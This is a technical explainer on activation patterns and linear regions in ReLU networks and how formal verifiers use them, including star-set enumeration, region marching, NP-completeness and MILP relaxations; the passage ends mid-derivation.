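# Activation patterns in ReLU networks and how they are used to speed up formal verification

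## What is an activation pattern, and how does it fix the function a ReLU network computes?

A ReLU network is a neural network made of two kinds of steps. An affine step multiplies numbers by constants, adds the results and then adds another constant. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged. Such networks classify images, control simulated robots and compute turn advisories that keep aircraft apart. Formally verifying a network means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing can check only a sample of it.

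An activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off for a given input. The network computes the same affine function on all inputs that share a pattern. Properties of a single affine function are easy to verify, but verifying the whole network is hard because there can be so many patterns.

### Layers, phases and patterns

The smallest network in Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has one input x and the output max(0, 2x + 1). The ReLU's input, 2x + 1, is called the unit's pre-activation. When x ≥ −1/2, the pre-activation is at least zero and the unit outputs it unchanged, which is the unit's active phase. For smaller x, the unit is in its inactive phase and outputs zero.

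A feed-forward network stacks many such units in layers, with no loops. Each unit in a layer forms its own weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies the ReLU. Writing one layer's weights as a table W with one row per unit, and its biases as a list b, a network with two hidden layers computes

z1 = W1·x + b1, h1 = ReLU(z1)

z2 = W2·h1 + b2, h2 = ReLU(z2)

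f(x) = W3·h2 + b3

Here z1 and z2 are the pre-activations, and W1·x is shorthand for the weighted sums, one for each row of W1. The activation pattern of an input x is the list of phases of all units in both hidden layers when the network runs on x. A partial pattern fixes the phases of some units and leaves the others open.

Papers differ on whether a pre-activation of exactly zero counts as active or inactive. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) counts it as active, which is the convention used here. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) counts it as inactive. The unit outputs zero either way, so the choice changes how some patterns are labelled but not the function the network computes.

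### The affine function of a pattern

Suppose the phase of every unit is known. An active ReLU then multiplies its pre-activation by 1, and an inactive one multiplies it by 0. For a whole layer, these factors form a diagonal matrix D, a square table with the ones and zeros along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Substituting D1 and D2 for the two ReLU steps gives

f(x) = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

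No ReLU is left, so the brackets multiply out as in school algebra:

f(x) = A·x + c, where

A = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1 and

c = W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3

A and c depend on the weights, the biases and the pattern, and x affects them only through the pattern. Stargalla and colleagues define the construction for any number of layers, with each additional layer contributing another W and D to the product.

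Each entry of A is the coefficient of one input, and it equals a sum over all paths from that input to the output. A path contributes the product of the weights along it if every unit on it is active, and zero otherwise. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) uses this formula in one of its proofs.

A network with two units shows this at a size that fits on paper. Its inputs x1 and x2 both range over [−1, 1], and its output is

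y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

We call the two hidden units the sum unit and the difference unit. When both are active, two paths lead from x1 to y, each with a product of weights equal to 1, so x1 has the coefficient 2. The two paths from x2 have products 1 and −1, which cancel, so the output is 2·x1. When only the sum unit is active, the paths through the difference unit contribute nothing, and the output is x1 + x2.

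### The region of a pattern

The formula A·x + c is correct only on inputs that produce the assumed pattern. These inputs form the pattern's activation region, which the same substitution lets us describe with linear inequalities. The first layer's pre-activations, W1·x + b1, are affine functions of x whatever the pattern. For a given D1, the second layer's pre-activations, W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2, are affine too. Each active unit's pre-activation must be at least zero, and each inactive unit's must be below zero. In a network with 300 ReLUs, 300 linear inequalities therefore define each region, though many may be redundant.

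The inputs that satisfy a linear inequality form a half-space, which lies on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Intersections of convex sets are also convex, so every activation region is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. Hanin and Rolnick prove this layer by layer. Among inputs for which the units in earlier layers keep the same phases, the next layer's pre-activations are affine, so each unit in that layer adds just one more linear inequality.

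The layer-by-layer argument matters because the boundary of a deeper unit is not flat over the whole input space. Stargalla and colleagues work through a small example with two hidden layers. If we call the network's inputs s and t, the function it computes simplifies to ReLU(t − ReLU(s)) − t. The second-layer unit with pre-activation t − ReLU(s) changes phase where t = ReLU(s). This boundary follows the line t = 0 for negative s and the line t = s for positive s, so it bends at s = 0, where a first-layer unit changes phase. Inside any one activation region of the first layer, the boundary is straight.

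Some activation patterns do not occur for any input. If one unit has the pre-activation x and another has x − 1, the second cannot be active while the first is inactive. The 2020 paper *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* gives a similar example in a two-layer toy network. It also states the general result that each pattern that does occur has its own convex region, and the regions of different patterns never overlap. A linear-programming solver can test whether a given pattern occurs by checking whether its inequalities have a common solution. Wang, in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, builds all the regions of small networks in this way, cutting the existing pieces with each new unit and keeping the nonempty ones.

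All four lists of phases occur in the two-unit example. The two boundaries are the diagonals of the square and divide it into four triangles.

| Sum unit | Difference unit | Inequalities | Where in the square | Output y | Upper limit of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | right triangle | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 < 0 | top triangle | x1 + x2 | 2 |
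| inactive | active | x1 + x2 < 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | bottom triangle | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 < 0, x1 − x2 < 0 | left triangle | 0 | 0 |

The largest output over the square is 2, and the network reaches it along the entire right edge, where x1 = 1. Neighbouring formulas agree on the diagonals, so the pieces join without a jump. For instance, 2·x1 and x1 + x2 are equal where x1 = x2 ≥ 0.

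### Activation regions and linear regions

Two different patterns can have the same affine function. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x. For positive x its left unit is active and its right unit inactive, and for negative x the phases swap. There are two patterns, one on each side of zero, and one affine function. (At x = 0 both pre-activations are zero, which strictly speaking adds a third pattern for a single point. Stargalla and colleagues use the term "proper" for activation regions of full dimension, and by that count there are two.)

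A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine function. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so the whole number line is one linear region. Hanin and Rolnick show that linear regions are, up to their boundaries, unions of activation regions, so there are never more linear regions than activation regions. They also find that the two usually almost coincide, because for almost all choices of weights, two different patterns that each leave at least one unit active in every layer have different gradients. The clearest exception is when all the units in a layer are off, which makes the output constant regardless of the other units and merges many activation regions into one linear region.

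Linear regions can lack the convexity that makes activation regions convenient. For example, the function ReLU(t − ReLU(s)) − t equals −t at (s, t) = (2, 1) and at (−2, −0.5), which belong to the same linear region. Their midpoint, (0, 0.25), has the value 0 and belongs to a different linear region. Stargalla and colleagues count seven activation regions, five of them full-dimensional, and three linear regions for the network that computes this function.

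Papers often confuse the two notions. Stargalla and colleagues find six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use and trace several small errors to the confusion. One concerns Wang's algorithm, which merges activation regions that touch and have the same function. In a plane, the regions should also share a stretch of boundary line, because two regions that meet only at a corner don't form one open connected region.

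The activation region is more useful for a verifier because its inequalities come directly from the weights and can go into a linear program unchanged.

### The verification query

Albarghouthi points out that nobody can write a formula for what it means to recognise a cat, so we cannot prove that a classifier is correct in general, and instead considers narrower properties that do have a formula. A verifier takes the negation of such a property and searches for an input that violates the property. Elsaleh and colleagues define a verification query on a network f as an input set X and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The verifier must determine whether some x in X has f(x) in Y. The answer is SAT (satisfiable) if such an x, called a counterexample, exists, and UNSAT if none does, which means the property holds.

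In the two-unit example, suppose the property to verify is y ≤ 2.5. The input set is the square, and the forbidden set is y > 2.5. The output never exceeds 2, so no input in the square produces a forbidden output and the answer is UNSAT.

Two kinds of query are common in the field. Robustness queries test whether a small change to an input can change a classifier's answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, describes benchmarks that include classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. In one set of queries, every number may move up or down by up to 2/255 of its range, a change that a viewer would hardly notice. The input set is a very small box in 3,072 dimensions, and the forbidden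 set contains every output for which the classifier's answer is one of the nine wrong classes.

Safety queries about a controller may instead cover every state in which the controlled system can be. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train a network V that is meant to mark the states from which a given controller stays safe for ever: a state x counts as safe if V(x) ≤ 0. With h(x) ≤ 0 as the safety constraint itself, for example a minimum distance from an obstacle, the marking is trustworthy if two conditions hold for every state:

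- if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0, so that no marked state already breaks the constraint;
- if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x′) ≤ 0 for the next state x′, so that the system never leaves the marked set.

Together these conditions guarantee safety over unlimited time, although each concerns at most one step ahead. To check the condition on the next state with a query, Yang and colleagues combine the value network, the controller and the system's dynamics into one network with two outputs, V(x) and V(x′). A counterexample is a state where V(x) is at most zero and V(x′) is above zero. This works when the controller and the dynamics are also piecewise linear, which they assume. The competition includes nine control tasks from this work under the name cersyve. These tasks have only two to six state dimensions, but the inputs can vary over their whole range, whereas a robustness query allows only very small changes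 to thousands of inputs.

### One pattern, one linear program

A linear program is a problem in which all conditions, and the quantity to maximise if there is one, are linear. Solvers for these problems are fast and return either a solution or a proof that there is none. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), a query consists of a linear program for the property and the affine steps, and a list of ReLU constraints, which are the only nonlinear part. Each ReLU constraint has two linear phases. In one, the pre-activation is at least zero and the output equals it. In the other, the pre-activation is at most zero and the output is zero. Once every phase is fixed, the whole query is a linear program.

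Because the affine function is already multiplied out, the program needs no variables for the hidden units. It searches for an x that satisfies the inequalities of the input set and the activation region, and for which A·x + c lies in the forbidden set. For the top triangle of the example, it searches for x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 with x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5. No such pair exists. Three more programs rule out violations in the other triangles, and the four together prove y ≤ 2.5.

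One linear program per activation pattern is enough when the forbidden set is defined by a single list of linear conditions that must all hold. The CIFAR-10 queries forbid nine wrong classes, each with its own list of conditions, so each pattern needs up to nine programs.

The programs also replace strict inequalities with non-strict ones, since standard solvers cannot handle strict ones. This does no harm on the boundary between two regions, where both formulas agree, but it can matter for the forbidden set. Yang and colleagues search for outputs of at least zero, although the correct condition is above zero, and accept that an input exactly on the edge may be wrongly reported as a counterexample. In the two-unit example, the property y ≤ 2 is true, but a program that searches for y ≥ 2 finds the right edge of the square, where y = 2.

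### Soundness, completeness and stable units

A verifier is sound if it returns UNSAT only when no counterexample exists, and SAT only with a genuine counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Solving one linear program for every pattern would be sound and complete, apart from rounding and the edge cases just described. But there are soon too many patterns for this to be practical, so working verifiers branch on one phase at a time.

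A verifier that gives up completeness needs much less computation. In the two-unit example, each pre-activation lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is correct and takes almost no computation, but it is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. A verifier that stopped there would be sound but would have to return "unknown". Albarghouthi divides verification methods into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate.

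A soundness theorem applies to an algorithm that uses exact arithmetic, but the programs that implement it round numbers and have bugs. The competition scores a correct answer at 10 points and an incorrect one at −150. Two of its benchmarks are designed to catch errors, one by encoding logical formulas whose answers are known in advance and the other by including counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, eight of thirteen tools had at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample. The counts ranged from 1, for tools including the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for an early prototype. Because of rounding, an input very close to the limit may be a counterexample in one implementation of the network but satisfy the property in another, so the organisers had to settle on one reference implementation to make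 such cases reproducible.

A ReLU is stable if it keeps one phase over the whole input set, and unstable otherwise. Only unstable ReLUs add to the number of patterns in a query. Verifiers detect stable ReLUs by computing lower and upper bounds on each pre-activation, as *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes. A lower bound above zero proves that the ReLU is always active, and an upper bound of at most zero proves that it always outputs zero. If zero lies between the bounds, the verifier has to treat the ReLU as unstable. It may still be stable, because the bounds can be looser than the true range.

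Both units of the example are unstable over the full square. On the smaller box with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both pre-activations lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so both units are stable and active. The network then computes 2·x1, and one linear program is enough to decide any query whose forbidden set is a single list of linear conditions. A stable unit stays stable when the input set shrinks, and an unstable one may become stable. Verification therefore tends to be easier on a tiny box around an image than on a controller's whole state space, where the inputs range widely enough for many units to change phase.

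## How many activation patterns are there, and can a verifier list them all?

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with N units has at most 2^N activation patterns. The collision-avoidance networks that researchers often use to test verifiers have 300 units, which gives a maximum of about 2 × 10^90 patterns. Far fewer patterns occur when a network has few inputs, because all the units depend on those same inputs, which rules out many combinations of active and inactive units.

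### One layer of units

Adding a third unit, ReLU(x1 − 0.5), to the two-unit example creates such a constraint. The new unit is active when x1 is at least 0.5. Three units have eight conceivable patterns. If the sum unit and the difference unit are both inactive, then x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 − x2 < 0. Adding these gives 2·x1 < 0, so x1 is negative and the third unit is inactive too. The pattern (inactive, inactive, active) therefore never occurs. The other seven do, because the line x1 = 0.5 cuts the right, top and bottom triangles in two and misses the left one.

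A general formula gives the same number. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer, each unit changes phase on a hyperplane, which is a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. Serra and Ramalingam (2020), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, use a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky, which states that N hyperplanes divide the input space into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

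full-dimensional regions, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of N. For three units and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

In the plane, a new line crosses each old line at most once, so m − 1 old lines cut it into at most m pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two. Starting from one region, the first three lines therefore add at most 1, 2 and 3 regions. In higher dimensions, the old hyperplanes also cut the new one into pieces, and each piece adds one region.

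The count is exact if the hyperplanes are in general position. In two dimensions, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Randomly chosen weights satisfy this condition with probability 1. If the third unit were ReLU(x1), all three lines would pass through the origin and only six patterns would occur.

When N is much larger than d, the sum is close to N^d/d!, which grows polynomially with the number of units but exponentially with the number of inputs. Sixteen units give 2,517 regions with four inputs and 6,885 with five. With 16 or more inputs they give 65,536, which is 2^16. Geometry alone therefore excludes no patterns in the first layer of an image classifier that has more inputs than first-layer units. (These counts cover the whole input space, and a small box around one image may meet only a few of the regions.)

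### What depth adds

Arranging units in several layers can produce many more regions than putting the same number in one layer. For example, with one input x between 0 and 1, the outputs of two units can be combined into t = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If a second layer applies the same formula to t, one of its units changes phase at t = 1/2, which happens at both x = 1/4 and x = 3/4. The first layer maps both halves of the interval onto the same values of t, so each later cut appears in both halves. Ten such layers use 20 units and have 1,024 patterns, whereas 20 units in a single layer with one input have at most 21.

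Serra and Ramalingam credit Montúfar and colleagues (2014), among others, with constructing networks whose number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Wang adapts Montúfar and colleagues' folding idea to construct networks whose number of regions is known exactly. With d inputs, each hidden layer before the last multiplies the number of regions by ⌊n/d⌋^d, where n is the layer's width. With two inputs and ten units per layer, each additional layer multiplies the number by 25.

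Adding one deeper unit can create more regions than the one-layer formula allows because the unit's boundary can bend. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a network in which three first-layer units divide the plane into seven regions. The boundary of one second-layer unit forms a closed ring through six of them, which raises the total to 13, whereas a fourth straight line could have raised it to at most 11.

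Depth can also limit the count. If only three units of a layer are active on some region, the layer's output varies there in at most three dimensions, so later layers can split the region into fewer pieces. Serra and Ramalingam tighten the known upper bounds by using the trained weights to account for this bottleneck. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, a unit whose bias is zero or below can be active only if an active unit in the previous layer feeds it through a positive weight. They use such facts to bound how many units of a layer can be active, and how many can be unstable, when k units of the previous layer are active. These smaller numbers replace the full layer width in the binomial sums.

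They tested the new bound on networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 22 hidden units split between two layers. It closed 98.3% of the gap between the older bound and the true count when the second layer had a single unit, and 73.1% when the first layer had one. When the layers had similar widths, it closed at most 1%.

### Typical networks

The folding example needs carefully chosen weights, so it tells us little about the networks people train. Hanin and Rolnick study random weights instead. They prove that the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume, in any large enough cube, is at most

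(T·N)^d / d!

when N is at least d. T is a constant that depends on how steep the units' pre-activations are and how tightly the biases cluster. Apart from T, the bound is the same for shallow and deep networks. To create many regions, a typical unit would have to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves. That takes either very steep slopes or slopes and biases that fit together precisely, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that neither is likely at random or easy to learn by gradient descent.

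The claim about trained networks rests on experiments, because the proof does not show that T stays small during training. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The counts started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for 60 units, and changed little over 20 epochs. The experiments covered only these two-dimensional slices of a 784-dimensional input space. For networks with fewer units than inputs, the theorem gives only the trivial bound of 2^N on the number of regions in the full space.

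Exact counts in full input spaces agree with the theorem when the dimension is low. Gaines and Bi trained small networks on artificial clustering problems and listed every region. The table shows their average counts for networks with five inputs and 16 units per layer, alongside the values from the one-layer formula for the same total number of units.

| Hidden layers | Units N | Regions found | One-layer formula for N units | 2^N |
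|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 32 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 48 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 4 | 64 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 1.8 × 10^19 |

The formula predicts the number of regions to within a factor of two, even though it ignores depth. The deepest networks have fewer regions than a single layer with the same number of units would. Wang finds the same tendency in random networks with seven inputs and ten units, sampling 5,000 networks for each of seven layer arrangements. Some of the deeper networks have layers of only two or three units, and these bottlenecks probably explain part of the difference.

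For a network with N = 300 units and d = 5 inputs, N^d/d! is about 20 billion. That is far fewer than 2^300, but still too many regions to list quickly.

### Counting exactly, and counting by sampling

There is probably no efficient way to compute the exact number of regions. Wang proved that deciding whether a network has more than K linear regions is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Stargalla and colleagues show that with two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. With one hidden layer that question is easy, but computing the exact count is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region that they compare. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. With two or more hidden layers,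 under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate the count within an exponential factor. The simple formula for one hidden layer is consistent with the #P-hardness result because the formula assumes general position, while the hardness result covers arbitrary weights.

An alternative that takes little compute is to run the network on many inputs and count the distinct patterns. This can undercount the patterns but never overcount them, because every recorded pattern does occur. Undercounting is likely when there are many patterns or small regions, since k inputs reveal at most k patterns and random inputs rarely hit small regions. In the three-unit example, the line x1 = 0.5 cuts off two corner regions, each with 1/32 of the square's area. Twenty random points hit a given corner region slightly less than half the time, and hit both about one time in five.

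Sampling real data instead of random points introduces a bias. Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training data tend to have more neighbours than the average region. Sampled counts can still be useful for comparing networks, but whether a lower count means faster verification has to be tested separately.

Serra and Ramalingam avoid the problem of small regions by sampling patterns rather than inputs. They encode the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), with each phase as a 0-1 variable. They then add random parity constraints, each requiring the number of active units in a small random group to be even or to be odd. Each constraint removes roughly half of the remaining patterns, whatever the size of their regions. If the program often still has a solution after r constraints, there are probably at least about 2^r patterns. This gives a lower bound with a known probability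 of being correct, and on networks with many regions it is orders of magnitude faster than exact counting. But Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, write that no method has been shown to estimate the number of regions accurately without listing them.

### Following every path with star sets

A verifier that lists regions needs to avoid testing all 2^N patterns to find the ones that occur. For one hidden layer, *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses a known algorithm to visit the regions between hyperplanes and solves one linear program per region for each output condition. The running time is polynomial in the number of units when the number of inputs is fixed, and exponential in the number of inputs.

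In deeper networks, the boundaries of later units depend on the phases of earlier ones. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) handles this by passing whole sets of inputs through the network, one unit at a time. It builds on an earlier method by Tran and colleagues, implemented in the tool NNV. A "path" in the paper is an activation pattern.

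The method represents each set as a star set. A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix G and a list P of linear inequalities, and it contains all points c + G·α for which α satisfies P. At the start, c is zero, G is the identity matrix and P describes the input set, so α is simply the network's input. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Apply the next layer's weights W and biases b by replacing c with W·c + b and G with W·G. P does not change.
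2. Take the units of the layer in order. For each one, use linear programs to find whether its pre-activation can be positive on the set, negative, or both.
3. If it is never negative, leave the set alone. If it is never positive, set that coordinate to zero.
4. If it can be both, copy the set. Add the inequality "pre-activation at least zero" to one copy. Add "at most zero" to the other, set its coordinate to zero there and put one of the copies on a waiting list.
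5. After the last layer, check whether the set meets the forbidden outputs. If it does, return SAT. Otherwise take the next set from the waiting list.
6. When the list is empty, return UNSAT.

Each set that reaches the output corresponds to one activation region, and its P contains the inequalities that define it. In the three-unit example, the sum unit splits the square in two, and the difference unit splits each half again. The third unit splits three of the resulting four triangles. It doesn't split the left triangle because x1 is never positive there, so step 2 rules out the active case. The method ends with seven sets and never creates one for the eighth pattern, which no input can produce.

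Bak and colleagues tested their improvements on ACAS Xu, a flight-tested system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers compressed a 2 GB table of advisories into 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. Testing four properties on each network gave 180 queries, each with a ten-minute limit. The original method, which processed sets layer by layer, similar to a breadth-first search, solved about 90 queries. Depth-first search, which follows one set to the output before returning to the others, solved about 120. The gain came mainly from queries with counterexamples, because the search can stop when it finds the first one.

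Solving fewer linear programs raised this to about 145. The program keeps one concrete point from each set, and the sign of the pre-activation at that point settles half of step 2. It also keeps a zonotope, the image of a box under an affine map, that encloses the star set. The smallest and largest values on a zonotope are simple sums, and the program skips the linear program when these values show that a unit keeps one phase. This is sound because anything true of the whole zonotope is also true of the star set inside it. With two more refinements of these bounds and 12 parallel threads, the program solved all 180 queries, each in less than ten minutes.

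On another query, property 9 on a single network, NNV and the new program both explored 338,600 paths, but NNV took 12,576 seconds and the new program took 88. The gap reflects differences in implementation as well as these improvements, since NNV is written in Matlab. Neurify, which bounds the outputs with a relaxation and splits the problem where needed, took 393 seconds, so it would have been the faster tool if Bak and colleagues had compared it only with the original program.

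### Moving from a region to its neighbours

Reachable Polyhedral Marching explores the input space itself, and it needs only a starting point:

1. Run the network on an input inside some region and record the activation pattern.
2. Compute the affine function for this pattern and one inequality for each unit.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities. To test one, leave it out and use a linear program to see whether the others already imply it. Each inequality that remains describes a face of the region.
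4. For each face, find the pattern on the other side. Units whose boundary contains the face may change phase, and all others keep theirs.
5. Put every pattern not seen before on a list, take the next one from the list and return to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

Usually only one unit changes phase at a face. Vincent and Schwager prove a rule for faces where the boundaries of several units, sometimes in different layers, coincide. The search finds every region because one can get from any region to any other by crossing faces.

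Suppose the search in the three-unit example starts at (0.25, 0), where the sum and difference units are active and the third is inactive. All three inequalities describe faces of this region, and crossing each face leads to a new pattern. In the left triangle, x1 is already negative, which makes the inequality x1 < 0.5 redundant, so the search never crosses the line x1 = 0.5 from there and never produces the impossible pattern.

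Gaines and Bi use a similar search for their counts. They also prove that, for almost all weights, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. With five inputs and 300 units, regions have at most ten faces on average, so nearly all of the 300 inequalities that define an average region are redundant. Identifying the others can take up to 300 linear programs per region, although Vincent and Schwager report that a quick bounding-box test sometimes removes 90% of the redundant inequalities first.

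On ACAS Xu, Vincent and Schwager compared RPM with an exact layer-by-layer method and with Marabou, a verifier that branches on phases, using one processor core for each. Two of the four networks violated the property, and RPM found a counterexample in 0.01 seconds on both. The layer-by-layer method took 5.45 and 6.66 seconds, and Marabou took 0.70 and 1.49. On the two networks that satisfied the property, RPM had to visit every region in the input set, which took 19.72 and 31.92 seconds. That was about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method took, but less than Marabou's 40.13 and 54.07. Vincent and Schwager present stopping at the first counterexample as an advantage over all existing exact methods, but the depth-first search of Bak and colleagues also does this.

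Stargalla and colleagues list more than a dozen algorithms for enumerating or counting regions. One of them, by Lezeau and colleagues (2026), returns each linear region as a union of convex pieces.

### Where enumeration pays

Listing regions is most useful when the list itself is part of the answer. Vincent and Schwager study an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. They combine the camera model, the controller and the aircraft's motion into one network that maps the current state (sideways position and heading) to the next. RPM listed the network's 93,298 regions in 44 hours. Each region has its own affine function A·x + c, so they found every equilibrium by solving A·x + c = x for each region and checking whether the solution lies inside it. There were three, two of them stable. They then worked backwards 51 steps from a small set around each stable equilibrium and obtained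 13,805 convex sets of states from which the aircraft is certain to approach one of the two. A verifier that returns only SAT or UNSAT does not produce these sets.

The number of regions rises quickly with the number of steps predicted. Vincent and Schwager trained a model of an oscillator with two inputs and 40 hidden units, which has 248 regions. Chaining ten copies to predict ten steps ahead gives 33,946 regions. Because this model has a continuous inverse, the inputs that lead to a connected set of outputs are also connected, so RPM could stop at the edge of that set of inputs. It visited 2,735 regions and finished in one minute instead of 16.

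More inputs soon make a complete list impractical. Gaines and Bi stopped their search after 8 million regions on two 128-unit networks, one with eight inputs and one with ten. An image classifier has thousands of inputs. Even if only 50 of its units are unstable on a small box around an image, the one-layer formula gives a maximum of 2^50 patterns there, about 10^15.

Enumeration also takes just as long when the property is easy to prove. Property 1 of ACAS Xu requires one output to stay below 1,500, and on one of the networks that output never reaches 1. Neurify can prove this almost at once with a coarse relaxation, but path enumeration still visits every region, even those whose outputs are far from the forbidden set. To avoid this, a verifier has to bound the output for a partial pattern and discard all of its completions together when the bound proves the property.

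## Why do verifiers branch on ReLU phases?

A verifier that branches on phases starts with no phase fixed and computes a bound on the output that holds for every activation pattern. It fixes the phase of a ReLU only if that bound is too loose to settle the query. It may never fix a phase when the property is easy, but a hard property can leave it with about as many cases as there are patterns. Complexity theory suggests that every complete verifier is this slow on some queries.

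### Verification is NP-complete

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. An activation pattern can serve as this proof for a verification query because a computer can solve the pattern's linear program in polynomial time, but finding the pattern is slow.

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, credit the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex with showing that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. To prove the second condition, it is enough to translate one problem already known to be NP-complete, such as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or".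 The question is whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true.

One of the benchmarks in the field's annual competition, SAT ReLU, consists of 3-SAT formulas rewritten as networks with one hidden layer. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. The following construction fits that description:

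- Each input ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true).
- For the clause "x1 or x2 or not x3", one unit computes ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3)). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- The output y1 is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units.
- For each variable x, two more units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The output y2 is the sum of these terms.

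The forbidden outputs are those with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. The condition on y2 forces every input to be exactly 0 or 1, and the condition on y1 then requires every clause to be true. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A polynomial-time verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

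The construction needs one input for every variable, so it doesn't contradict the polynomial running time for networks with a fixed number of inputs. NP-completeness also concerns only the hardest queries. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU queries, whose formulas had up to 100 variables. A fourth tool, PyRAT, found a satisfying assignment for each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

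### A phase as a 0-1 variable

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) lets us write all the phases of an unstable ReLU into one problem. Let p be the unit's pre-activation, with known bounds l < 0 < u, and let z be its output. We add a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ p

z ≤ p − l·(1 − d)

z ≤ u·d

Setting d = 1 gives the active phase. The constraint z ≤ p − l·(1 − d) becomes z ≤ p, which together with z ≥ p gives z = p. Since z ≥ 0, p cannot be negative. Setting d = 0 gives the inactive phase. The constraint z ≤ u·d becomes z ≤ 0, which together with z ≥ 0 gives z = 0. Since z ≥ p, p cannot be positive. At p = 0 both values of d are possible, and both give z = 0.

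Stable units need no d variable because a single linear equation describes each of them. The d variables in a solution give the phases of the unstable units, so a MILP solver that searches over their values is searching over activation patterns.

### The triangle relaxation

The problem becomes an ordinary linear program if each d may take any value between 0 and 1. To see what this allows, we can look for the largest z that some d permits at a given p. As d rises, the limit u·d rises and the limit p − l·(1 − d) falls, because l is negative. The largest z is where the two limits are equal, at

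d = (p − l) / (u − l)

Inserting this value into z ≤ u·d gives

z ≤ u·(p − l) / (u − l)

Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ p, this inequality defines a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's graph runs along two of its sides. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues note that the triangle is the convex hull of that graph between l and u. It is therefore the tightest relaxation that uses only p and z. It is loosest at p = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −u·l/(u − l). The error there can reach 1 with bounds of −2 and 2, but is less than 0.1 with bounds of −0.1 and 2.

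In the two-unit example, both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, so each output satisfies z ≤ p/2 + 1. Adding the two inequalities gives

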